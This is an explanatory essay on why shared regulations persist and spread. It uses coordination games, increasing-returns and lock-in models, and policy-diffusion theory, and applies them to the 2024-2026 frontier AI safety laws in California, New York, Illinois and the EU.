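# Why harmonized regulation resists change: coordination, increasing returns, policy diffusion and frontier AI rules

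## Harmonized rules and the frontier AI laws in question

Harmonized regulation consists of rules that several jurisdictions (countries, states or provinces) have made the same or nearly the same, by agreeing on a common text or by copying one another. Examples include road signs, food labels and accounting standards. Common rules spare firms the cost of meeting many different ones. They may also be hard to change, because a government that wants to alter its own version has to consider all the others that keep theirs. Economists and political scientists have studied this difficulty mostly in older fields such as technical standards, environmental law and tax. Since 2025 it has also come up in AI regulation, as California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted similar rules for the companies that build the most capable models.

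### Convergence and harmonization

Convergence is an increase over time in how similar the rules of different jurisdictions are, whatever the cause. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, measure its degree by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values scatter around their average. If the scatter shrinks between two dates, the rules have converged. The direction of convergence is the movement of the average towards stricter or laxer rules.

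Suppose three countries cap the lead in paint at 100, 200 and 600 parts per million, and ten years later at 180, 200 and 220. The caps have converged, because their standard deviation has dropped from about 216 to about 16. The average has also fallen from 300 to 200, so this is "upward convergence", or convergence towards stricter rules. But the country that began with the tightest cap has loosened it, so upward convergence in a group does not mean that every member became stricter.

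These measures cover the policies governments adopt, not their effects. Holzinger and Knill deliberately study only adopted policy because they think the adoption of a programme is a poor predictor of its implementation. The same caution applies to AI, where two states could enact identical text and enforce it quite differently.

They also use "harmonization" in a narrow sense, for cases where international or supranational law obliges governments to adopt similar policies. The EU's regulations fit that sense. The wider sense includes rules that one government copied from another, and it suits the American AI laws, since no treaty or statute binds New York to California's text. A government under a legal duty has to persuade its partners or break the agreement before it can change course, while a government that copied a rule can, at least on paper, amend its law in the next session.

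### Four ways to arrive at similar rules

Governments may agree on a rule, as EU members do when they pass a common regulation. One government may also copy another's rule because it seems to have worked there or merely because it has become the norm.

Competition can also make governments' rules more alike. Holzinger and Knill describe governments that lower their standards for fear that firms will move away, which can end in a "race to the bottom" where all of them settle near the same lax level. They add that competition can instead raise standards, depending partly on whether a rule governs a product or the process of making it.

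Finally, governments may adopt similar rules without influencing each other, because they face the same problem and it has an obvious remedy. Two river towns might each raise their embankments after the same wet winter, for example. This possibility is easy to forget, which leads to many mistaken inferences. A map on which more states adopt a law each year is weak evidence that states are copying each other, because it would look much the same if every state were responding to the same event at its own pace.

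Holzinger and Knill list a fifth cause, imposition, in which an outside power forces a policy on a government, typically by attaching conditions to a loan. Imposition matters little for the spread of frontier AI rules. In the United States, roughly similar pressure has worked against AI regulation. A presidential order of December 2025 threatened the federal funding of states whose AI laws conflict with national priorities. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, the order led Colorado, Utah, Texas and other states to repeal or trim AI legislation, but did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

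### Spread, persistence and lock-in

All of these causes explain how rules become alike, but rules may stay alike for reasons unrelated to how they spread.

Suppose ten countries copied a nutrition label from an eleventh. The wording, dates and drafters' letters might prove the copying, but they wouldn't explain why the label is still in use thirty years later. Shoppers may like it, or food companies may have built their packaging lines around it and oppose any change. To find out, a researcher would have to look at what happened when somebody tried to amend the label, or work out what a country would lose by amending it alone. Evidence that a rule spread by copying is easily mistaken for evidence that it will be hard to remove.

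A rule's spread and persistence don't show whether it is good. A bad rule can spread quickly, and a good one can last for a century because people are content with it. Lock-in means that a rule persists because it is hard to leave, even when a better one is available. Stability alone does not show lock-in. Most countries have driven on the same side of the road for generations, and switching would be very difficult, but hardly anyone regards this as a trap, because driving on the other side would be no better.

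Anyone claiming lock-in therefore has to show that a better alternative exists, and that governments fail to adopt it because of what they would lose by leaving the current rules, rather than because of contentment, indifference or a lack of votes. They also have to say for whom the alternative would be better. If a laxer AI law would please developers and alarm most voters, its failure to pass is ordinary politics, not lock-in. For AI rules, showing that a better alternative exists is probably the harder part, since there is little evidence so far about which rules work.

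### Coordination problems and cooperation problems

How well a common rule holds depends a good deal on the kind of problem it solves. In a coordination problem, no one wants to deviate once everyone agrees on a rule. Where everyone drives on the right, a driver who goes left gains nothing and risks a collision, so the rule needs little policing.

In a cooperation problem, each party gains by undercutting the rest. If neighbouring countries all tax company profits at 25 percent, any one of them can attract firms by charging 20. If they all do this, they end up with roughly the firms they had before and less revenue. An agreement to stay at 25 therefore needs support such as monitoring or a penalty, and without it the shared rate can break down even though every government would prefer to keep it. A shared rule of the road, by contrast, can outlast its usefulness because nobody will switch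 alone. Ten years without change would be unsurprising for the road rule but would need explaining for the tax rate.

Governments seem to have reasons both to match each other's AI safety rules and to ask less of developers. A developer that sells in every state would rather write one set of documents than three, and a state that departs from the common text adds paperwork for perhaps little gain. But a state that hopes to attract AI companies, or a country that hopes to overtake a rival, may do better with looser rules. The worry is that nobody will be able to improve the rules if the pressure to match is stronger, or that the rules will not last if the pressure to loosen them is stronger.

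### The frontier AI rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. Under the three state laws, a model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. The rules centre on the frontier safety framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

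The main rules, by date:

- **May 2024, the Seoul commitments.** At the time of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The promise is voluntary. The text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies.
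- **July 2025, the EU's Code of Practice.** The EU's AI Act, a regulation of 2024, places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it would enforce the duties with fines.
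- **September 2025, California's SB 53.** The state enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.
- **December 2025, New York's RAISE Act.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act after lawmakers agreed to change it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's briefing.
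- **July 2026, Illinois's SB 315.** Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to hire an outside auditor wait until 2028.

Under all of them, a developer writes a safety framework, publishes it and follows it. The overlap is looser in Europe, where signatories of the Code need to publish only a summary, and only if the public needs it to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Act also presumes that a model belongs in its top tier from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

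The three states' laws are alike partly by design. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then rewrote its law, and the new version closely tracks California's in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). After Illinois acted, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a national standard in practice, since developers will offer their models in those states and across the country.

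The likeness between the American laws and the European Code is harder to explain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, doubts that the EU exported its model. It points instead to companies, academics and civil society groups that advised on several drafts at once between late 2023 and 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, backed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, and chaired a working group for the Code after Newsom vetoed the bill. A simpler explanation may be that governments on both sides of the Atlantic were turning industry practice into law. California's legislature noted in the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers were already voluntarily writing and publishing such frameworks.

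That history is relevant to how the rules spread. Whether they will persist matters too, because the drafters knew they had little evidence to work with. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments reserved the right to change their approach because the science was still evolving. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's safety chapter, the experts who led the drafting warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon stop singling out the most advanced models. They had written the chapter for some 5 to 15 companies, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, and the European Commission says that its AI Office will review the Code at least that often.

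The state laws also provide for regular review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* require state agencies to report yearly, from 2028 and 2029 respectively, and to include any updates they recommend.

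In California the department can only make recommendations, and these must take account of the thresholds in federal law and international standards. If its staff came to think that computing power was the wrong measure, they would be asking the legislature to abandon a definition that New York and Illinois now share almost word for word. The legislature could do so, but the value of the yearly reviews will depend on how much California would lose if it changed its definition alone and whether the other two states would follow.

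## Models of why a common rule persists

How much a government loses by changing a shared rule alone depends on what the other governments do next. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers a simple way to work this out. Suppose two regulators follow an old rule, and somebody has drafted a better one that both would be glad to share. The table gives one regulator's score for each combination of the two regulators' choices, counting everything that regulator cares about, such as public safety, local firms' costs and friction in trade.

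| | The other keeps the old rule | The other adopts the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the old rule** | 4 | 3 |
| **Adopt the new rule** | 0 | 5 |

Both shared rules are stable. When both regulators follow the old one, a regulator's payoff drops from 4 to 0 if it switches alone, because it pays for the change and its firms now face two different laws. When both follow the new one, a regulator's payoff drops from 5 to 3 if it goes back alone. Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice if the other doesn't change. So two regulators can go on using the old rule even though both prefer the new one.

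Whether a regulator should switch depends on p, the probability it assigns to the other switching. Keeping the old rule has an expected payoff of 4 − p and switching has an expected payoff of 5p, so switching is better only if p is above two thirds. A regulator that puts the chance at 60 percent should therefore keep the old rule, even though it thinks the other will probably switch.

Switching alone loses 4 points compared with staying, while staying alone loses 2 points compared with switching. The two-thirds threshold is the loss from switching alone divided by the sum of the two losses, or 4/6. Improving the new rule lowers the threshold slowly. The shared new rule would have to score 7 instead of 5 to bring it down to one half.

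The new rule is payoff-dominant because both regulators score more when they share it than when they share the old one. The old rule is risk-dominant because it is the better choice for a regulator that doesn't know what the other will do and treats both choices as equally likely. Staying then brings 3.5 on average and switching 2.5. Given the same payoffs, a cautious regulator and an ambitious one could reasonably choose differently.

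*Standardization in Decentralized Economies* (Auriol and Benaim, 2000) describes a 1993 result by Michihiro Kandori and colleagues about large groups of short-sighted players who keep adjusting to one another and occasionally make mistakes. Over the long run, such a group settles on the risk-dominant choice, whichever choice it started with. With the scores above, even a group that had adopted the new rule would eventually return to the old one. A few legislatures with lawyers and long memories may well behave differently, and laboratory experiments are probably a better guide to how people handle such games. With many governments instead of two, the threshold becomes a critical mass, the number of adopters beyond which others gain by joining without pressure.

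The table also assumes that the new rule suits both regulators equally well. Ahdieh (2015), in *Coordination and Conflict*, describes a dispute among scholars of financial regulation about how often that holds. Chris Brummer argues that the main obstacle to common rules is usually the uneven burden of adjusting to them, rather than mistrust or missing information, because any common rule will be closer to one country's existing law than to another's. Ahdieh replies that regulators can still want to match each other's rules even when they disagree considerably about which rule to adopt.

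The arithmetic partly supports both of them. Suppose the new rule resembles what one regulator already does, so that sharing it scores 5.8 for that regulator and 4.2 for the other. Both regulators still prefer sharing it to sharing the old rule. But the favoured regulator will now move if it thinks the other is at least about 59 percent likely to move too, while the other regulator needs a likelihood of about 77 percent.

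### Excess inertia

So far the regulators have chosen without seeing each other's choice, but real legislatures act one after another and can read each other's statutes. If one regulator adopts the new rule first, the other gets 5 by adopting it too and 3 by keeping the old rule, so it follows. A leader that foresees this will adopt the new rule, and both end up with 5 without a treaty.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, whose 1985 model helped to found this field, asked whether an industry could get stuck on an obsolete technical standard. They found that when all firms want to switch and know that the others do too, the industry switches. When firms are unsure of each other's preferences, the industry can keep the old standard even though every firm would rather change, because a firm that moves first cannot be sure the others will follow. This is called excess inertia.

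In the example, suppose the leader suspects that the follower may privately dislike the new rule, perhaps because of a difficult coalition partner, and would then never adopt it. The leader gets 5 from going first if the follower is willing and 0 if it is not, but keeps at least 4 by waiting. Going first is therefore better only if the leader is more than 80 percent sure that the follower is willing. If two regulators are both willing but each is only 75 percent sure of the other, both wait, and neither learns that the other would have followed within the year.

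Talking helps regulators switch together, as long as they can believe each other. In the table, a regulator that secretly plans to stay scores 4 if the other stays too and 3 if the other leaves. It has no reason to lure the other into moving, so the other can reasonably believe it when it says "we will switch if you do".

This no longer holds if one payoff changes. If companies move to escape a stricter new rule next door, a regulator that stays behind might score 4.5. A regulator that means to stay then gains by promising to switch, so its promises are not very credible. The threshold for switching also rises from two thirds to eight ninths. If governments compete for AI companies in this way, joint announcements of good intentions would do less to move them off an existing common rule than if they only wanted their rules to match.

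Farrell and Saloner found that talk removes inertia when both sides want to move but can add to it when they disagree. A reluctant follower that says "no" in advance stops a leader who might otherwise have gone ahead and drawn it along. Their later paper, *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988), compares negotiating before anyone commits, as standards committees do, with one party committing first and hoping the rest follow. The committee is slower but reaches agreement more often. American states can use either method, since their legislators can negotiate a common amendment or one state can pass its own.

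A group can also switch standards when it would be better off staying. If a few early movers expect everyone to follow, they may rush the group into a new standard that strands users of the old one and does more harm than good overall.

### Converters

A converter, such as a traveller's plug adapter, makes different standards work together. The legal counterpart is a recognition clause, under which compliance with one jurisdiction's rule counts as compliance with another's. Firms then don't have to satisfy two laws, which makes it easier for a government to leave the common rule.

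Suppose such a clause raises the lone switcher's score from 0 to 2. A regulator that switches alone then loses 2 points instead of 4, and one that stays alone still loses 2. The threshold falls from two thirds to one half, so a regulator will switch if it thinks the other is slightly more likely than not to switch too. Making the shared new rule 2 points better would lower the threshold by the same amount, but drafting the clause is probably easier.

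The effect of a clause accepting documents written under the other government's rule depends on whose law contains it. If the government that keeps the old rule accepts documents that follow the new one, the switching government's firms can write one set for both places. The switching government could instead accept documents that follow the old rule, but then its new rule would bind only the firms that choose it.

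A clause that works in both directions can cancel its own effect, because it makes both leaving and staying behind safer. If it also raises the score of the regulator that stays behind from 3 to 4, because that regulator's firms no longer suffer from the mismatch either, the regulator loses only 1 point by staying alone, and the threshold returns to two thirds. Whether a frontier AI statute recognizes other laws, and which ones, therefore affects both how hard it is to leave the common text and how strongly a departure would pull others along.

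### Many adopters in sequence

Many firms choosing at different times generally can't negotiate with one another as two regulators can. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled such firms in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The version he published in 1989 has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

In a simple model, companies choose between two formats for their safety reports, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and a company's preferred format is worth 2 points more to it. Each earlier adopter of a format makes it worth 1 point more, because there are more templates to copy and more auditors who can read it. The companies choose one at a time in random order, and each choice is final.

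At first each company chooses the format it prefers, so the lead of one format over the other rises or falls by one at random with each company. When A is two ahead, a company that prefers B values the two equally and, by assumption, still chooses B. When A is three ahead, A is worth one point more than B even to that company. From then on both types of company choose A, so its lead keeps growing and A is locked in.

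The lead is likely to come soon, after nine adoptions on average. Each format starts with an even chance of winning, but once the first company picks A, A's chance rises to two in three. The companies' preferences are evenly balanced, so nobody could have predicted the winner from them. The winner depends on which companies happened to choose early, and later choices do not reverse the result.

In this model, small incentives that would have decided the outcome early on have no effect later. When A is three ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 point would bring the next company that prefers B back to B. When A is ten ahead, the same company would need more than 8 points to choose B, and a company that prefers A would need more than 12.

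In this version neither format is worse overall, so companies as a group lose little by standardizing on either. A larger loss requires formats that improve at different speeds. Suppose all companies are alike, and A is worth 10 points to the first adopter and 0.1 points more with each later one. B starts at 9 points but gains 1 with each adopter. Every company picks A because A is worth more to it when it chooses. The twenty-first company gets 12 points, but it would have got 29 from B if the previous twenty had chosen B.

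The adopters in Arthur's model choose once, cannot wait, and look only at how many others have already adopted, whereas legislatures can amend their laws, delay decisions and consult each other. The model fits the firms and auditors who build their work around a law better than it fits the governments that pass it.

The benefit of company also has to keep growing. Arthur notes that if the gains from adoption level off, both technologies may survive. Auriol and Benaim turn this into a general result about how much people mind being incompatible:

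- **They mind a great deal**, as with traffic signs, electrical norms and drug formulas. The group always ends up with one standard, but sometimes an inferior one.
- **The benefit rises in proportion to the number of users**, as with telephones and fax machines. The group ends up with the better standard.
- **The benefit tapers off as users accumulate**, as with video recorders. Several standards may coexist, and there is no lock-in.

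A frontier developer saves work when a second state adopts the same law as the first, but saves less when a tenth does, because by then it has long had suitable documents. AI paperwork would then be more like the video recorder than the road sign, and lock-in would be unlikely. But Auriol and Benaim assume a steady stream of newcomers with varied tastes, some of whom will always try the less popular standard. Three American states and the EU are too few to fit that assumption.

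### The keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873. By the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs that did not jam were appearing. One had a main row of ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY.

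Paul David, an economic historian, attributes this to three conditions. First, typewriters and typists had to match, so businesses bought the keyboard typists knew and typists learned the keyboard businesses had. Second, a layout became cheaper to use as more people used it. Third, a typist's training was hard to undo, while makers could change a machine's keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

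David argues that the industry standardized too early on the wrong keyboard layout. As evidence he cites a different layout, which August Dvorak patented in 1932. US Navy experiments in the 1940s reportedly showed that typists who switched to it would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

The part of this story that applies most readily to regulation is that change is harder for some people than for others. A legislature can rewrite a definition quickly, much as a factory could rearrange the keys, but compliance staff, inspectors and auditors then have to change their habits. If the parallel holds, lawmakers will tend to fit new laws to companies' existing procedures, even when nothing in the old law still requires those procedures.

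### From markets to politics

In 2000 the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that these mechanisms also operate in politics, probably more strongly than in markets. He took four sources of increasing returns from Arthur: set-up costs, learning, coordination and adaptive expectations. With regulation, each source burdens different people.

**Set-up costs.** A legislature spends months on hearings and negotiates wording. A regulator hires staff, builds a reporting system and writes guidance. A developer writes its safety framework and decides who signs off on a release, and an auditor works out a method and wins clients. Most of this spending can't be recovered whether or not the law changes, so it is a reason to keep the law only to the extent that a change would make people spend the money again. Changing a threshold might oblige a regulator to edit a few pages, while replacing published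 frameworks with government licences would make nearly everyone start over.

**Learning** ties people to a rule only if the skills they gain under it are useless under another. Agency staff get better at spotting weak risk assessments, and company lawyers learn what the agency will accept. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, a trade article on why one reactor type dominates the industry, notes that operating experience has raised output across different families of reactors. Much of what an auditor learns about testing an AI model for dangerous biological knowledge would likewise remain useful under a different statute, but knowledge of one agency's forms would not.

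**Coordination.** The two-regulator table shows this effect. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of railways, where a track gauge becomes more valuable as more connecting railways use it. In regulation, firms are like the railways that run trains across the border. They pay for each difference between two laws, and a legislature feels the cost only when firms complain, raise prices or leave. A legislature that doesn't care about the costs of a few very rich companies might score moving alone at 3 rather than 0. The threshold would then be one third, and the common rule would hardly bind it. The strength of this mechanism therefore depends on how much lawmakers care about firms' costs, which is more a political matter than an economic one.

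**Adaptive expectations.** People invest in what they expect to last. An audit firm trains staff in California's definitions if it thinks New York and Illinois will keep them too, and the trained staff then become a reason to keep them. Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, model countries that choose between an ordinary and a new technology for cutting pollution. The new one becomes cheaper to run as more countries use it, but switching to it costs more when many countries switch at once. Sometimes the starting point determines the outcome. But when countries are patient, switching is cheap and each country benefits greatly from others' adoption, the same starting point can lead to full adoption or to none, depending on what countries expect each other to do.

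Easy switching thus doesn't guarantee that a group finds the better option, and it makes it easier for a group to abandon a good one out of fear that others will leave. The paper's remedy is for countries to announce a long-term target in advance, so that their expectations converge. Governments that share an AI rule might get a similar effect by promising to reconsider the same definition on a set date.

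*Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David 1994), published some years before Pierson's work, makes a related argument about institutions. It points out that shared experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone in charge. It also compares an organization's codes and channels of information to durable machinery. A government office that has learned to sort incoming reports into certain categories can't easily drop those categories, even if no outsider cares about them.

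Pierson argues that the problem is worse in politics because the forces that sometimes correct markets are weak there. A firm that sells a poor product loses customers to rivals and may go bankrupt, but citizens who dislike a law cannot switch to a different one. It is hard to tell how well a law works, especially one meant to prevent rare disasters, so people learn slowly from its failures. Politicians who would bear the burden of a reform now may be out of office when the benefit arrives. Lawmakers also often make institutions hard to change so that their successors cannot undo them.

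These are tendencies, and federal systems soften some of them. A company can compare California with states that have no such law. The AI laws also provide for regular reviews, so somebody has to look at the evidence even when the issue won't decide an election. But a legislature that ignores a review doesn't suffer as a firm does when it loses customers.

Urpelainen (2009), in *All or Nothing*, uses the same reasoning to explain why international harmonization so often fails. As each country's regulatory institutions become established, adjusting to a foreign rule becomes harder. In a case study of chemical testing, rich countries agreed to accept each other's test data but not the notices that companies file before making or selling a chemical. Urpelainen attributes the difference to how entrenched incompatible national systems had already become. He advises harmonizing early, while an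 issue is new, and one benefit he cites is that leaving the common rule becomes harder with time. That is a benefit if the early rule is good, but a reason to worry when drafters know they have little evidence, as the drafters of the AI rules did.

### The dispute over lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have attacked this line of argument since 1990, beginning with the keyboard. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they pointed out that Dvorak himself was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies during the war. In a 1956 test for the US government's purchasing agency, typists needed more than 25 days of training on Dvorak's layout to get back to their old speed, and QWERTY typists who received extra practice then improved faster than they did. Later studies put the advantage of the Dvorak layout at a few percent at most.

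If that is right, staying with QWERTY was sensible, since hardly any employer would pay for a month of retraining to gain a few percent. The keyboard then shows that an early choice can last for a century and be costly to reverse, but not that typists would be better off with another layout. This removes the most famous example of the models but doesn't undermine their logic, which never depended on typewriters.

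Their broader criticism is that people use "path dependence" for quite different things. As Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) puts it, the idea that the past influences the future is "hard to quibble with". The controversial claim is that the past traps people in choices that no longer suit them. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three degrees, and illustrate them with the contest between the VHS and Beta formats for home video:

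- **First degree.** An early choice lasts, but does no harm. VHS and Beta were equally good, and one of them had to win.
- **Second degree.** The choice turns out to be regrettable, but nobody could have known. Beta later proved better, after VHS had already won.
- **Third degree.** People could have had something better, or could have it now, at a cost worth paying, and they fail to act. Consumers know that a move to Beta would repay its cost and still don't move.

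Only third-degree path dependence is an error that can be remedied and can amount to lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare. If people are losing money because they can't coordinate, someone can earn some of that money by organizing them, for instance by renting out machines cheaply or insuring early adopters. If organizing them would cost more than it gained, they are better off staying where they are.

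The survival of the threshold of 10^26 operations in the American AI laws is first-degree path dependence if another number would have done equally well. It is second-degree if computing power later turns out to be a poor guide to danger, but changing the definition would cost more than it is worth. It is third-degree if lawmakers know of a better measure whose benefits would exceed all the costs of switching to it, but the states keep the threshold because none will change first.

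David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, objects to the classification of path dependence into degrees rather than rearguing the keyboard case. He argues that the third degree is nearly empty by definition. If everyone could gain even after covering all the costs of moving, rational people would already have moved, so examples should be scarce. For David, lock-in means only that a system has entered a region it cannot leave without some outside shock or new force. That region may be good, bad or no worse than any other.

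David also thinks the costs of escape should count. In the earlier example, the two regulators on the old rule would each gain 1 point from the new one. If negotiating and redrafting cost each of them 0.5, staying is a third-degree error. If it costs 1.5, Liebowitz and Margolis would see no error, because the move isn't worth making. David would still ask whether the regulators could have avoided the old rule at the start, when choosing the new one might have cost nothing extra. The losses from that early choice are real even if undoing it would now cost more than it gained.

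People also cope with bad choices as they go along. David's example is the year-2000 bug. Programmers patched the software they had, although a different design would have avoided the problem. Governments do the same when they issue guidance or adjust a definition without changing the structure of a law. A flawed rule may therefore never become a scandal, even though the cost of working around it adds up every year.

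Both sides make good points, and much of their disagreement is about whether to judge a law before or after it is adopted. Someone deciding whether to amend an existing law should ask, with Liebowitz and Margolis, whether the change is worth its full cost today. Someone drafting or copying a law should ask David's question, because they can still avoid the cost of replacing it later.

Their optimism about markets is harder to apply to statutes, because nobody owns a better AI law and stands to profit from its adoption as the owner of a better video format would. David also notes, following the economist Oliver Williamson, that the state may be able to fix what private parties cannot. That helps consumers stuck with a poor video format, but when governments themselves are stuck, the remedy has to come from agreement among them or from a higher authority. American states have the US Congress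 above them, but no legislature stands over both California and the EU. On the other hand, governments are few and can talk easily, which should make excess inertia less likely among them than among thousands of typists.

### Vested interests

A rule can also last for reasons unrelated to coordination. Suppose that one country requires companies to hire outside auditors. The requirement does little good and costs the public 10 million dollars a year in higher prices, which nobody notices. The auditors earn 6 million from it, so they hire lobbyists and testify at every hearing. Established companies may also defend the law, since they have already built the systems it demands and newcomers have not. The law survives because of this support, even though no neighbouring country has a similar one.

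Switching costs alone can also make a rule persist. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) survey both switching costs, which tie people to their own past choices, and network effects, which tie them to the choices of others, and treat the two as separate causes. A country whose firms would all have to rewrite their manuals may keep an old rule even if it has never traded with another country.

The two-regulator table shows how this differs from a coordination problem. A regulator held back only by coordination will adopt the new rule once it is sure that the other will. But if the auditors' lobby makes keeping the old rule worth 5.5 to a regulator whatever the other does, the regulator will keep it even when the other is certain to switch. Recognition clauses, joint announcements and a common date for change would not alter its choice. It would switch only if domestic politics shifted or the auditors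 were compensated for dropping their opposition.

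## Models of how rules spread between governments

Lobbying or the risk of a mismatch with neighbouring countries can keep a rule in place. Models of policy diffusion address the separate question of how several governments came to share it. In these models, one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) describe four mechanisms in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal symposium on the worldwide spread of free markets and democracy: learning, competition, coercion and emulation. To attribute a rule's spread to one of these mechanisms, a researcher also has to rule out that the governments acted independently.

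Under each mechanism a government responds to something different, and this affects whether it has a reason to keep the rule later.

### Learning, competition, coercion and emulation

A government that learns treats other countries' experience as evidence. Their choices change what it believes a policy would do at home, but not what the policy would actually do there. Suppose a health ministry thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a new warning label reduces poisonings. A neighbour adopts the label, and poisonings there fall. If a fall is 80 percent likely when the label works and 40 percent likely when it doesn't, the ministry should now put the chance at about 57 percent. The same result in a second country raises it to about 73 percent. If a third country then adopts the label and sees no fall, the chance drops to about 47 percent.

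Learning therefore gives a government no lasting reason to keep a rule. It can drop the rule if later evidence is unfavourable, and it loses nothing extra by leaving while others stay. Real governments, however, can't study every country, so they look at neighbours or famous successes. If they copy a few leaders and ignore what they know themselves, they can all make the same mistake. They may also learn selectively. One article in the symposium found that rich countries cutting their public payrolls acted on evidence that this helped the economy and discounted evidence that it didn't. A rule that spread in this way could stay in place after the case for it had failed.

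Under competition, one government's policy choice changes the payoffs of other governments' choices, as when countries undercut each other's taxes on company profits. For this to happen, governments must know who their rivals are, and the policy must affect investment or exports fairly soon, since politicians do not plan for the distant future. The model predicts that a country will respond to its close competitors rather than to the most powerful countries.

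Competition can give a government a reason to keep a rule as long as its rivals keep theirs. A country that reversed its tax cut alone would lose the investment that the cut protected. Competition can therefore sustain a shared low tax even if every government would prefer a higher one, but it does not sustain a shared high tax in this way.

Under coercion, a government adopts a policy in response to threats or rewards from a more powerful actor, such as a lender that attaches conditions to a loan. Some governments accept such loans because they want an outsider to impose the conditions. Once the loan ends, its conditions no longer give the government a reason to keep the policy. A government that never wanted the policy can then drop it, unless companies and officials have built their work around it.

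Simmons and colleagues also describe softer forms of coercion that last longer. A powerful country's rule can become a focal point, the option everyone expects everyone else to choose. Each follower then has a reason to keep the rule even if the powerful country stops pressing others to follow it. Large countries can also make staying out of an agreement worse than it used to be. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls this "go-it-alone power" and gives the example of Mexico, which opened its economy after the United States and Canada had agreed on free trade.

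Finally, a government that emulates others adopts what respected countries or experts regard as proper. It can't tell whether one policy works better than another, so it follows the prevailing theory or the countries with which it shares a language, religion or history. Many countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights, for example, but welfare spending rose as a result only in developed countries. A government has a reason to keep a rule it adopted this way as long as the rule is respectable. That could be a long time if the law exists mostly on paper, because keeping it requires little of the government.

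These mechanisms overlap, and one adoption can involve several. A focal point or a rival's tax rate changes what a government loses by abandoning a common rule on its own, but persuasive evidence or a prestigious example does not. Once firms have adapted to a rule, though, a government can lose more by abandoning it, however the rule spread.

### Trading up

Competition can also make rules stricter. The political scientist David Vogel explained how in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, and Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, restate the argument and the debate about it. Applied to lead in paint, it has four steps:

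1. A large, rich market bans the sale of paint with more than a trace of lead.
2. Foreign paint makers that sell there change their recipe, because they don't want to lose the market.
3. These exporters now favour the same ban at home. It would let them make one kind of paint instead of two, and it would burden local rivals that never exported and still use lead.
4. The exporters lobby alongside health campaigners, and their government adopts the ban.

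Political scientists call the alliance in the last step a coalition of "Baptists and bootleggers", after American laws against Sunday alcohol sales, which suited both churchgoers and illegal sellers. Vogel named the whole process the California effect because California's strict car emission rules had led other states to tighten theirs. The opposite is the Delaware effect, named after the state that attracted company registrations by offering the rules managers liked best.

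The legal scholar Peter Swire adds that a strict rule in one place shows that firms can meet it at reasonable cost. Governments elsewhere can learn from that even if their own firms export nothing.

Vogel and Kagan list four conditions that make trading up more likely: the rule governs a product, the strict market is large compared with the other country's, the change costs little relative to the value of access, and the other country's main export market is considerably stricter than the country itself. The political scientist Sebastian Princen adds that trade law must allow the strict country to turn away goods that break its rule.

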